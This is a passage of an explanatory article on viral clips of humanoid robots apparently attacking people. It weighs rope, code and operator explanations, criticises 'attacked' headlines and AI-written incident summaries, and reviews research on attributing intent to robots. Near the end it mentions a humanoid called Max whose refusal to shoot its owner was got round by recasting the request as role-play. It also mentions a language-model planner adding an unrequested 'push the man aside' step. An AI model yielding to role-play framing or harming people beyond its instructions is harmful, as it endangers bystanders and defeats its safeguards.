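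| The handlers ran a program that did not work as expected | New Atlas | None beyond the clip |
| An error in the code | heise online | None beyond the clip |
| A badly tuned balance correction | A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor | No named source |

Unitree confirmed none of them. New Atlas asked the company what went wrong but had received no answer when it published its article. TechSpot reported that Unitree had not commented on the cause or on whether the video was authentic.

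The rope theory is physically reasonable. The H1 is 1.8 metres tall, according to New Atlas. If the rope pulls sideways at a height of 1.7 metres with a force of 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, it exerts a torque of 34 newton-metres about the robot's feet. If the 47-kilogram robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres up, gravity would exert the same torque at a lean of nearly 5 degrees. If the rope holds the head still while the feet walk 0.3 metres forward, the body leans back by 10 degrees. A policy trained without ropes could respond badly to either.

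Being able to explain the clip isn't enough, however, when other explanations can do so too. What matters is how much more often one cause would produce such a clip than another:

$$\frac{P(\text{rope}\mid\text{clip})}{P(\text{code}\mid\text{clip})} = \frac{P(\text{clip}\mid\text{rope})}{P(\text{clip}\mid\text{code})}\times\frac{P(\text{rope})}{P(\text{code})}$$

Suppose that, before anyone watches the clip, a pull on the rope and a coding error seem equally likely to have caused the flailing. If a pull would cause flailing like this in 60 percent of cases and a coding error in 30 percent, then a viewer should consider the pull twice as likely as the error. If both would cause it in 60 percent of cases, the clip gives no reason to favour either explanation. Nobody has measured how often either one causes flailing like this.

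The robot's sudden stop may be a better clue, but only if we know whether its feet left the floor before an engineer cut the power. If the flailing ended because the feet left the floor, a balance policy seems a less likely cause, since DeREK and the suspended G1 in Dong and colleagues' baseline test both moved violently in the air. If the engineer cut the power at the same moment, as heise online reports, the robot would have stopped whatever the cause. Video may not show the order of these events because a button press may not be visible.

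#### Records that would decide

Engineers with access to the robot could settle most of this from its logs, if somebody saved them.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Controller mode and software version | Whether a policy, a stored motion or an operator was in charge when the flailing began |
| Joint commands, and the program that sent each one | Whether the software asked for the flailing, and whether two programs were sending conflicting commands |
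| Joint angles and torques | Whether the joints did what the commands asked |
| Trunk tilt and rotation readings | Whether the robot was really tipping or its sensors were wrong |
| Load on the feet and tension in the rope | Whether the feet carried weight, and when the rope pulled |
| Remote-control and power log | What the handlers pressed, and whether the robot stopped before or after they cut the power |
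| Uncut video with a matching clock | Which visible event came first |

If the rope was responsible, it should have tightened before the first large command, and the tilt readings should match the tilt in the video. A copy of the policy given the recorded readings should also reproduce the logged commands. A badly tuned balance correction would produce excessive commands even with a slack rope and normal readings. If the commands stayed small while the joints moved violently, the fault would lie in the motors or joint controllers, which no outlet suggested.

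Causes can also combine. The handlers might have started a walking program too early, while the robot was tied by its head, in which case both their mistake and the rope would have contributed to its behaviour. The logs could show that sequence, but engineers would have to repeat it without the rope to find out whether the rope was necessary to produce the behaviour.

### The robot at the lantern festival

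A clip from February 2025 shows another H1, in a traditional Chinese vest, lurching towards a crowd behind a barrier before security guards drag it back. Posts claimed that it had headbutted a woman. Black Dot Research, a Singapore fact-checker, searched in Chinese, matched the guards' uniforms to pictures of a lantern festival in Taishan on 15 February, and found the original video on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok (*Does this video show an AI humanoid robot attacking and headbutting a woman?*, 2025).

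The original included other camera angles and much sharper pictures, which showed no contact between the robot and anyone in the crowd. They also showed a shelf, not visible in the viral version, jutting out from the bottom of the barriers. Some commenters suggested that the robot's knees had hit the shelf and it had tipped forward. Black Dot Research considered this plausible but found no explanation from Unitree or the organisers, and rated the claim of an attack "unproven".

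### How "attacked" enters the record

Headlines often make stronger claims than the articles below them. Ngo's headline reads "attacking factory workers", but the text describes the robot as "flailing at engineers" in what appears to be a test. Boing Boing's URL contains "attacks human workers", but the article uses the phrase "seemingly attacking". People who see only the headline or the link get the stronger claim.

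Some of this language reappears in the OECD's monitor, which lists news articles under each incident and labels its summaries as AI-generated. According to OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction*, the robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer" because of a fault in its "auto-correction system". New Atlas had offered this only as a possible cause, and the entry does not mention that Unitree never confirmed it. The entry also classifies the event as causing injury or harm to people, although heise online reported no injuries.

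OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* appears to describe the same clip, this time as a "rogue" robot "attempting to free itself" from a crane. A robot whose balance policy pulls against a rope would make the same movements, so the footage can't establish that the robot was trying to escape. If the two entries describe one event, anyone who counts incidents in the monitor will count it twice.

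According to the OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee*, a programming or sensor error made the festival robot "attack" someone who had held out a hand. The entry doesn't mention the barrier and, like TechSpot, places the event in Tianjin, but Black Dot Research traced it to Taishan. The monitor's pages carry a warning that their contents don't represent the OECD's official views, but people who reuse the entries as data may not repeat it.

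OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) uses the milder "malfunctioned" instead of "attacked" for DeREK, whose crane collapsed. Even "malfunctioned" is a claim about the cause. If Liv's explanation is right, the robot's hardware and software may have worked as designed while people ran them in the wrong situation. "Thrashed" would have described the clip without implying a cause, and "moved towards" would do the same for the festival robot.

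These entries are still useful for finding incidents and the articles about them, but they aren't independent evidence. If ten outlets and a database all rely on one clip, they provide no more information about the incident's cause than the clip does, unless someone at one of them has spoken to a witness or seen a log.

### What the pictures can measure

Footage is good evidence of movement. In a video with 30 frames per second, a foot that travels 0.2 metres between consecutive frames is moving at about 6 metres per second. To measure that distance, the viewer needs something of known size as far from the camera as the foot. The clip must also run at its original speed, which the viewer can roughly check with a falling object. The object should take about ten frames to fall half a metre from rest, so if it takes five, the clip is running at twice its real speed.

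Fast shaking is harder to measure. In video shot at 30 frames a second, a joint shaking 27 times a second looks the same as one shaking three times a second. A fast tremor can therefore look like a slow wobble, which has different likely causes.

Footage often also shows how close people were to the robot and whether there was a barrier, which can matter more than why the robot moved. The China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) report *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) describes three shows in China with no physical barrier in front of the audience, one of which is the Urumqi show. At another, in Chengdu in February 2026, a robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path, moved into the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue injuries. At the third, at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face.

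An emergency stop is no substitute for keeping people at a distance. If a kick takes 0.4 seconds and the operator needs half a second to notice the danger and press a button, the foot reaches the child before the operator can react. The manager of another amusement park told China Newsweek that his staff clear people away before large movements and forbid fast ones while children are playing with the robot. He added that the industry has no common standard, so such precautions depend on each operator.

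Several accidents in which no barrier separated the robot from spectators suggest a common danger, but working out how often robots hit spectators would also require a count of the shows. Journalists report the injuries and have no reason to report the thousands of shows where nothing happens. China Newsweek also cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew in proportion, there could be ten times as many accidents without any change in the risk per show.

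### Harmless explanations and real injuries

A reassuring explanation needs evidence too. Heise online dismissed the idea that the H1 was aggressive and wrote that a coding error was probably responsible, but it had no more access to the code than the people who interpreted the footage as an attack. Its explanation is more likely, since software faults in robots are common and documented, though it is still a guess about this robot. Accepting it too readily could leave the actual fault in place, for instance if the rope was the cause and the engineers spent weeks searching the code.

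A blow can be dangerous even if it was accidental. In Xiangyang, the girl lost four teeth and needed three stitches in her face. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. But the museum was itself partly responsible for the show, and it was blaming a trainee employed by an outside technology company. The girl's family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but according to China Newsweek, nobody had produced them by late August 2026.

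## When is it warranted to say that a robot meant to do something?

Viewers who see an attack when a robot flails are attributing intent to it, as people also do with much simpler objects. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures.

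They asked a first group of 34 women to write down what happened. Thirty-three described living beings, nearly always people, and 19 told a connected story. A typical story had two men fighting over a woman. The remaining student described geometric shapes but called the large triangle "he" by the end.

Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 participants to treat the shapes as people, so the human terms in their answers are unsurprising, but their agreement is more striking. All but one described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and 33 thought the disc had entered the rectangle to hide or out of fear.

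A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One was about a prisoner escaping his killers, another about parents arguing over a child. Reversing the film also changed who seemed to hit whom. In the original, the large triangle rushes up to the small one, which then starts to move, so viewers see the large triangle strike. When the film is played backwards, the small triangle moves first and seems to be the attacker.

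Heider and Simmel concluded that viewers can't infer a motive from a movement alone. Viewers infer it from the surrounding events, and they tend to blame whatever moved first. If a clip begins just after a handler pulls a robot's rope, the robot can therefore appear to have started the trouble. Their film doesn't show that people see intent in every movement, however, because Heider and Simmel planned it as a series of scenes that included a fight and a chase.

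### How people explain what robots do

People seem less ready to see intent in a robot when they can choose a mechanical explanation. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 Italian speakers 34 invented scenes with iCub, a humanoid research robot. Each scene had three photographs and two explanations, one mechanical (such as calibration) and one mental (such as curiosity). Participants rated each scene on a slider from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental).

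The average was 40.7, about 0.6 standard deviations below the midpoint. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that it was significantly above 0, but this is a weak test because the slider can't go below 0, so any answer above 0 makes the average positive. The variation is more informative. Average scores for single scenes ranged from 10 to 78, and among the 89 participants who weren't familiar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations and 27 towards mental ones.

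Having a person in the picture may also affect the score. The 13 scenes with at least one person have an average score of 50, compared with 35 for the other 21, and eight of the nine scenes that scored above 50 show exactly one person. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they looked for scenes whose scores rise and fall together and didn't compare the averages. The scenes also differed in what iCub did and in how the explanations were worded, so the person may not be the cause of the higher scores.

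In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke showed 47 students pictures of a woman in a kitchen and 43 students pictures of a humanoid robot, with the same eight descriptions of behaviour. The two groups gave very similar ratings of how intentional the behaviour was. But a description such as "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner" already implies a mind, because nobody can lie by accident. Marchesi and colleagues add that the students who judged the robot were less confident in their ratings.

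In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf cite de Graaf and Malle's *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019) as further evidence that people explain robots using the same concepts they use for humans, such as beliefs and desires. In their own experiment, 155 people watched a video in which someone moves a ball from one cup to another while a Pepper robot looks away. Nineteen percent attributed the robot's behaviour to a belief that the person was deceiving it. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot afterwards.

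Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 studies in *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022) and found that people attribute mental states to robots more than to computers but less than to other people. They also found that questionnaire answers sometimes conflict with measurements of brain activity or non-verbal behaviour, so what people report about a robot may differ from how they react when it moves suddenly.

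#### When the robot makes a mistake

How a robot fails affects how much control people think it has. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019) showed 63 people videos of NAO, a small humanoid, failing at seven tasks. In one version of a scene, the robot drops a toy giraffe on the way to a box. In the other, it holds the giraffe securely and then throws it away.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Robot seems unable | Robot seems not to try | Share of variation explained |
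|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (control over its actions) | 2.12 | 2.80 | 18% |
| Blame | 1.55 | 2.04 | 9% |

Even the robot that threw the toy away scored below the midpoint of 3 on both measures, and viewers were no angrier with it or more inclined to put it away. Throwing was less predictable, and when van der Woerdt and Haselager took this into account, the difference in agency shrank and the difference in blame disappeared. In another experiment, Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch found that expressive movements made an abstract robotic object seem more intentional only when its behaviour was surprising. Many faults in real robots are surprising, and that alone may make them look deliberate.

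An obviously mechanical fault has the opposite effect. In *Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2021) had people play a melody with the robot iCub, which made an error in 60 percent of the repetitions. For half the participants it pressed a wrong key, as a person might, and for the other half it got stuck moving back and forth between two keys. The mechanical errors made participants less inclined to treat the robot as intentional. A jittering robot might therefore seem less hostile than one that kicks once, although a policy or a stored motion could produce either movement.

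Harris (2020) found that people used more human terms when explaining why moving shapes harmed one another than when explaining why they helped. When people predicted what the shapes would do next, they used more human terms for helping. People explaining a clip of a robot accident are explaining harm, so they may be more likely to describe the robot in human terms.

A viewer may also judge a robot for actions that a person controlled. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, an online study from 2026, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a bottle in a bin and rated the robot's reliability. A person was controlling the arm remotely, and the paper reports that the researchers did not mention this to the participants.

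### Three ways to predict a thrashing robot

These experiments measure what observers think, so they can't establish whether a robot had a goal. It is better to start by asking which description of the robot predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. In the *physical stance*, an observer uses the system's physical state and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, the observer relies on how the system is meant to work, as drivers do when they expect the brake pedal to slow the car. In the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

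Suppose a humanoid hangs from a crane, its arms and legs thrashing, while a handler stands to its left. An engineer taking the physical stance might know that a shoulder motor produces 30 newton-metres and that the arm has an inertia of 0.5 kg·m². Ignoring gravity, the arm accelerates at 60 radians per second squared and turns 17 degrees in a tenth of a second. To predict further ahead, the engineer needs to know the next torques, which depend on the policy. The engineer can predict them by taking the design stance, if they know that the policy learned to balance with its feet on the floor.

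The intentional stance requires the observer to choose a goal, and different goals give different predictions. The last column assumes that the policy has no cameras and that nobody touches the robot or changes its commands.

| Stance | Description of the robot | What should happen if the handler walks round to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Motors, masses and a rope exert these forces | No change, because the forces are the same |
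| Design | A balancing policy is running without a floor | No change, because the policy doesn't receive his position |
| Intentional, with balance as the goal | It wants to stay upright and believes it is falling | No change, because he is irrelevant to its balance |
| Intentional, with the handler as the goal | It wants to hit him | The blows should shift to the right |

#### What intentional language is good for

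Dennett's own example was a chess-playing computer. As Thellman and colleagues explain in the kitchen study, he thought its physical parts were too numerous and its program too complex for anyone to predict its moves from either. A human opponent does better by asking which move would be best for a player that wants to win.

People can also predict what some robots will do by knowing their goals. If a wheeled robot is driving to a given point and somebody puts a box in its way, an observer who knows the destination can predict, without calculating the network's output, that the robot will probably go round the box. People standing near a robot need a quick method like this because they have only seconds to predict what it will do.

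People can use intentional language about a robot without implying that it has experiences. Thellman and colleagues compare this to watching a cartoon in which Donald Duck angrily chases two chipmunks. Viewers understand his anger without believing that he exists. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) sets out a stricter view, on which a person attributes a mental state to a robot only if they believe the robot is really in that state. A remark such as "it wants to reach the charger" could express such a belief or just be convenient shorthand.

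#### Why it adds little for a balancing policy

Attributing a goal of balance to the hanging robot doesn't help an observer predict anything they couldn't already predict from its design, and taken literally, it leads to the wrong prediction. A rational agent that wanted to stay upright and knew it was on a rope would hang still. To explain the thrashing, an observer has to add that the robot falsely believes its feet are on the floor, which only restates the fact that its training always included a floor.

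Attributing the wrong goal to a robot can also put people in danger. A bystander who thinks the robot is angry with its handler may feel safe standing a metre behind the handler. Someone who knows that the policy can't detect people will stay out of reach of the robot's arms on every side.

People may choose between mental and mechanical language partly because they lack words for things between a mindless object and a person. Marchesi and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation for why answers on their slider tended towards the two ends. *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* found that a scheme based on rules the agent follows best fitted people's explanations of videos of both humans and robots, so such rules may offer a way to describe both. For example, "The policy moves a leg to correct a tilt" describes a rule that engineers can check.

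### What would show that a robot aimed at someone?

When people say "it meant to hit him" in everyday speech, they claim more than that a goal helps to predict the movement. According to a model by Malle and Knobe, which Thellman and colleagues summarise, people call an act intentional only if they see a desire for an outcome, a belief that the act will lead to it, an intention to act, the skill to do it, and awareness of doing it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes a related distinction between reasons, which refer to what the agent wanted and believed, and causes, such as a slippery floor, which require neither.

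No test of movement can settle whether a robot is aware of what it does. Tests can still show whether its movement was directed at a person, and four kinds of evidence would support that claim:

1. The robot's inputs contain information about the person, for example from a camera, a laser scanner or a written instruction.
2. The movement changes when the person moves, while everything else stays the same.
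3. If something blocks one way of reaching the person, the robot finds another.
4. The pattern repeats over many trials.

Engineers can test this safely with a padded dummy. Before each trial, they toss a coin to decide whether the dummy stands to the left or the right of the robot, and then record which side the robot strikes. A stored kick always goes to the same side relative to the robot, so it should match the dummy's position in about half of the trials. If the strikes have nothing to do with the dummy, the probability of nine or more matches in ten trials is

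$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}} = \frac{11}{1024} \approx 1.1\%$$

The coin matters because real people react to robots. If a man backs away from a robot that keeps walking in the same direction, the robot seems to follow him. If he walks towards a robot that is turning on the spot, it seems to turn to face him. Heider and Simmel noted a similar ambiguity when one figure moves behind another, which viewers can see as either a chase or a leader with a follower.

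Nine matches would not show what the robot was aiming at. Engineers could replace the dummy with a post of the same size to see whether the robot responds to human shape or to any nearby object. A robot that follows people to carry their shopping would also track the dummy, so they would have to check whether it slows down before contact. They could then put a barrier in its path, because a robot that seeks the dummy would go round it, while one that only walks forward would push against it.

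A homing missile could pass all four tests, but few people would say that it hates its target. The tests therefore support saying that a robot "aimed at" something in a limited sense, but they don't show malice or any other feeling. A robot that aims badly can also fail them. If it tracks the dummy but usually falls over before reaching it, engineers can't identify its target from the strikes alone and would have to look at its commands.

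### A robot that cannot locate a bystander

For a walking policy with only proprioception, the question of inputs nearly settles the matter. Let $o$ be the numbers the policy receives, $a$ its commands and $x$ the position of a bystander. Before any contact,

$$p(a \mid o, x) = p(a \mid o)$$

The Booster T1's policy receives 47 numbers as input, none of which comes from a sensor that detects people at a distance. Given the same numbers, the policy sends the same joint targets whether a child stands to the left, to the right or nowhere near.

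The joystick is an exception, because its operator can see the room. If the operator steered the T1 into somebody, the robot's path would pass the test with the moving dummy, but it would be the operator who aimed at the person. The policy would only have carried out the command.

Contact is another exception. A push of 50 newtons for a tenth of a second changes the speed of a 30-kilogram robot by 0.17 metres per second. The push also changes the joint angles and the rotation of the trunk. The policy responds to these changes, so it can react to a push and its direction, but a person, a swinging door and a tight rope can all produce the same readings.

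The reaction can look aggressive. A robot that starts to fall usually has to step in the direction of the fall to catch itself. If a handler pulls the robot towards himself with a rope to restrain it, the balancing policy may step towards him. He pulls harder, and the robot takes another step. On video the robot could seem to be chasing him, although it would stop if he let go.

Training doesn't reward the policy for seeking people out either. The T1's policy is rewarded for walking, and its simulator can imitate a push with just a force, without a simulated person. The policy also doesn't change once it is on the robot, so it can't learn from one collision to cause another. If the H1 in the factory clip ran a policy of this kind, it could not have picked out the men beside it, but nobody has published a record of which program it was running.

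### Robots that take their goals from a language model

The argument from missing inputs fails for a robot with cameras and a language model. Such robots come in two main designs. In one, a language model receives an instruction and a description or image of the scene, and outputs a list of steps such as "go to the table" and "pick up the cup". Separate policies carry out the steps. In the other, a single vision-language-action model produces the movements directly.

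Either design can direct a movement at a particular person. If someone tells the robot to hand a cup to the man in the red shirt, it has to find him, follow him if he moves, and perhaps go round a chair to reach him. Saying "It was trying to give him the cup" then helps predict the robot's behaviour and is probably the shortest accurate description of it. The goal came from the person who gave the instruction, but the robot's behaviour depends on that goal.

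A planner can also add steps nobody asked for. Suppose a user tells a robot to clear a corridor where a man is standing. The robot's language model might output "ask the man to move" or "push the man aside". If the plan includes the push and the robot carries it out, it would be wrong to say the robot hit him by accident, even though the user never mentioned him.

#### Goal, means or side effect

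Contact with a person can be the goal of a robot's plan, a means to something else, or a side effect. In the corridor, pushing the man is a means. If the robot strikes him while carrying a box past, the contact is a side effect. Engineers can tell these cases apart by changing the situation. For example, if they add an equally short route that avoids the man, a robot that only needs to deliver the box loses nothing by taking it, while a robot whose goal is to hit him would still go towards him.

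In safety tests by Choromanski and colleagues, for example, a robot arm closed a laptop with scissors on the keyboard. The instruction to close the laptop explains the movement. To test whether the arm aimed to break the screen, researchers could put the scissors beside the laptop. An arm with that aim might move them onto the keyboard, while one that was only following the instruction would close the lid.

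#### Evidence from text and from inside the network

A language model's instructions and plans are in words, so they provide evidence of intent that a walking policy doesn't, though each kind of record has a weakness.

| Evidence | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Full log of instructions and images | Whether a person supplied the goal | The log may leave out standing instructions from the developer |
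| The plan that the model wrote | Which target it passed to the lower-level policies | A policy may carry out the plan badly |
| Reasons that the model wrote | Which considerations may have affected the plan | The text may sound plausible without having affected anything |
| Repeated trials with reworded instructions | Whether the same goal persists | New wording may ask for something slightly different |
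| Changes to the network's internal activity | Whether the movement depends on a stored position of the person | The change may disturb other functions too |

Engineers can test whether a model's written reasons affect what the robot does by editing them. If the model writes that it is turning left to avoid a child, they can delete the mention of the child, let the model continue, and see whether the robot still turns left. If it does, the stated reason may have had no effect. They can also remove the child from the image and leave the text unchanged.

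Researchers may be able to calculate a person's position from the network's internal activity, but this shows only that the information is present. To test whether the robot uses it, they have to alter that activity so that it corresponds to a person two metres further left, and check whether the arm moves left as well.

The humanoid Max refused to shoot its owner until he turned the request into a role-play, which shows how much a goal can depend on wording. Because the owner chose both the target and the act, the incident is poor evidence that Max had a lasting wish to shoot him. There is good evidence that the refusal was unreliable, and this matters more for the safety of anyone else the robot could shoot.

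The statement "robots have no intent" is too broad. It can mean that robots have no conscious experience, which nobody can settle by inspecting a robot's joint commands. It can also mean that robots never direct their actions at people, which is false of any robot that hands someone a cup. If a robot is playing back a stored kick or running a policy limited to proprioception, engineers can support the claim that it isn't directing its actions at people by listing its inputs. If it has a camera and a language model, they have to test that particular system.

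Thellman and de Graaf write, with some caution, that robots act mainly on beliefs and desires about physical things and have no working theory of other minds. That is a reasonable assumption about a robot with a fixed program. But a robot's language model can output "he thinks the ball is under the blue cup", and only a test can show whether such a sentence changes what the robot does. The opposite mistake is to accept the model's words as proof of what the robot believes or wants. A robot that says it wants to hurt someone may have produced a line from a story, but its operators should still stop it.

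### Who answers for what the robot did?

Van der Woerdt and Haselager warn that when people blame a robot, its owners and developers may distance themselves from the harm, perhaps without noticing. Saying "it attacked" makes this easy because the sentence mentions only the robot. "It glitched" has the same effect because it suggests a random event inside the machine and draws attention away from who started the program and why a child was within reach.

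People may treat a robot's programming as its character. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* describes a line of thought in which a robot's behaviour is its personality because somebody programmed it that way. The programmer is then no longer part of the explanation. Giving one robot several personas may make responsibility even less clear. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), an exploratory analysis suggested that when a single robot had two identities, people spread the blame for its failures across both.

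A plain account of an accident names the people and their decisions. For the kick at the museum in Xiangyang, a reporter could write, "A robot's foot struck a five-year-old girl during a show that an operator was running without a barrier." The reporter would be claiming neither an attack nor a fault, and readers would learn of two things that somebody could have changed, the way the operator ran the show and the lack of a barrier.

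Calling an accident "operator error" can also hide other people's decisions. A trainee may have misjudged the distance, but other people chose to put the trainee in charge, approved a show without a barrier, or sold a robot that can kick without checking for people. Someone may also have written a reward function that rewarded standing up by any means, or run a balancing policy on a robot that was hanging from a crane. Each of these people controlled a different part of the risk, and an investigation that examines only the operator's actions will miss most of them.

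Evidence that a robot did aim at someone would not free these people from responsibility. Van der Woerdt and Haselager point out that something can be an agent without being responsible for what it does. A dog can bite on purpose, and we still hold its owner to account. They also cite the philosopher Peter Asaro's objection that punishing a robot is pointless if it can't feel the punishment. If a language model chose to push the man in the corridor, the investigators would want to know who connected it to a machine strong enough to do so, what instructions it had been given, and whether anyone had tested it with a dummy first.
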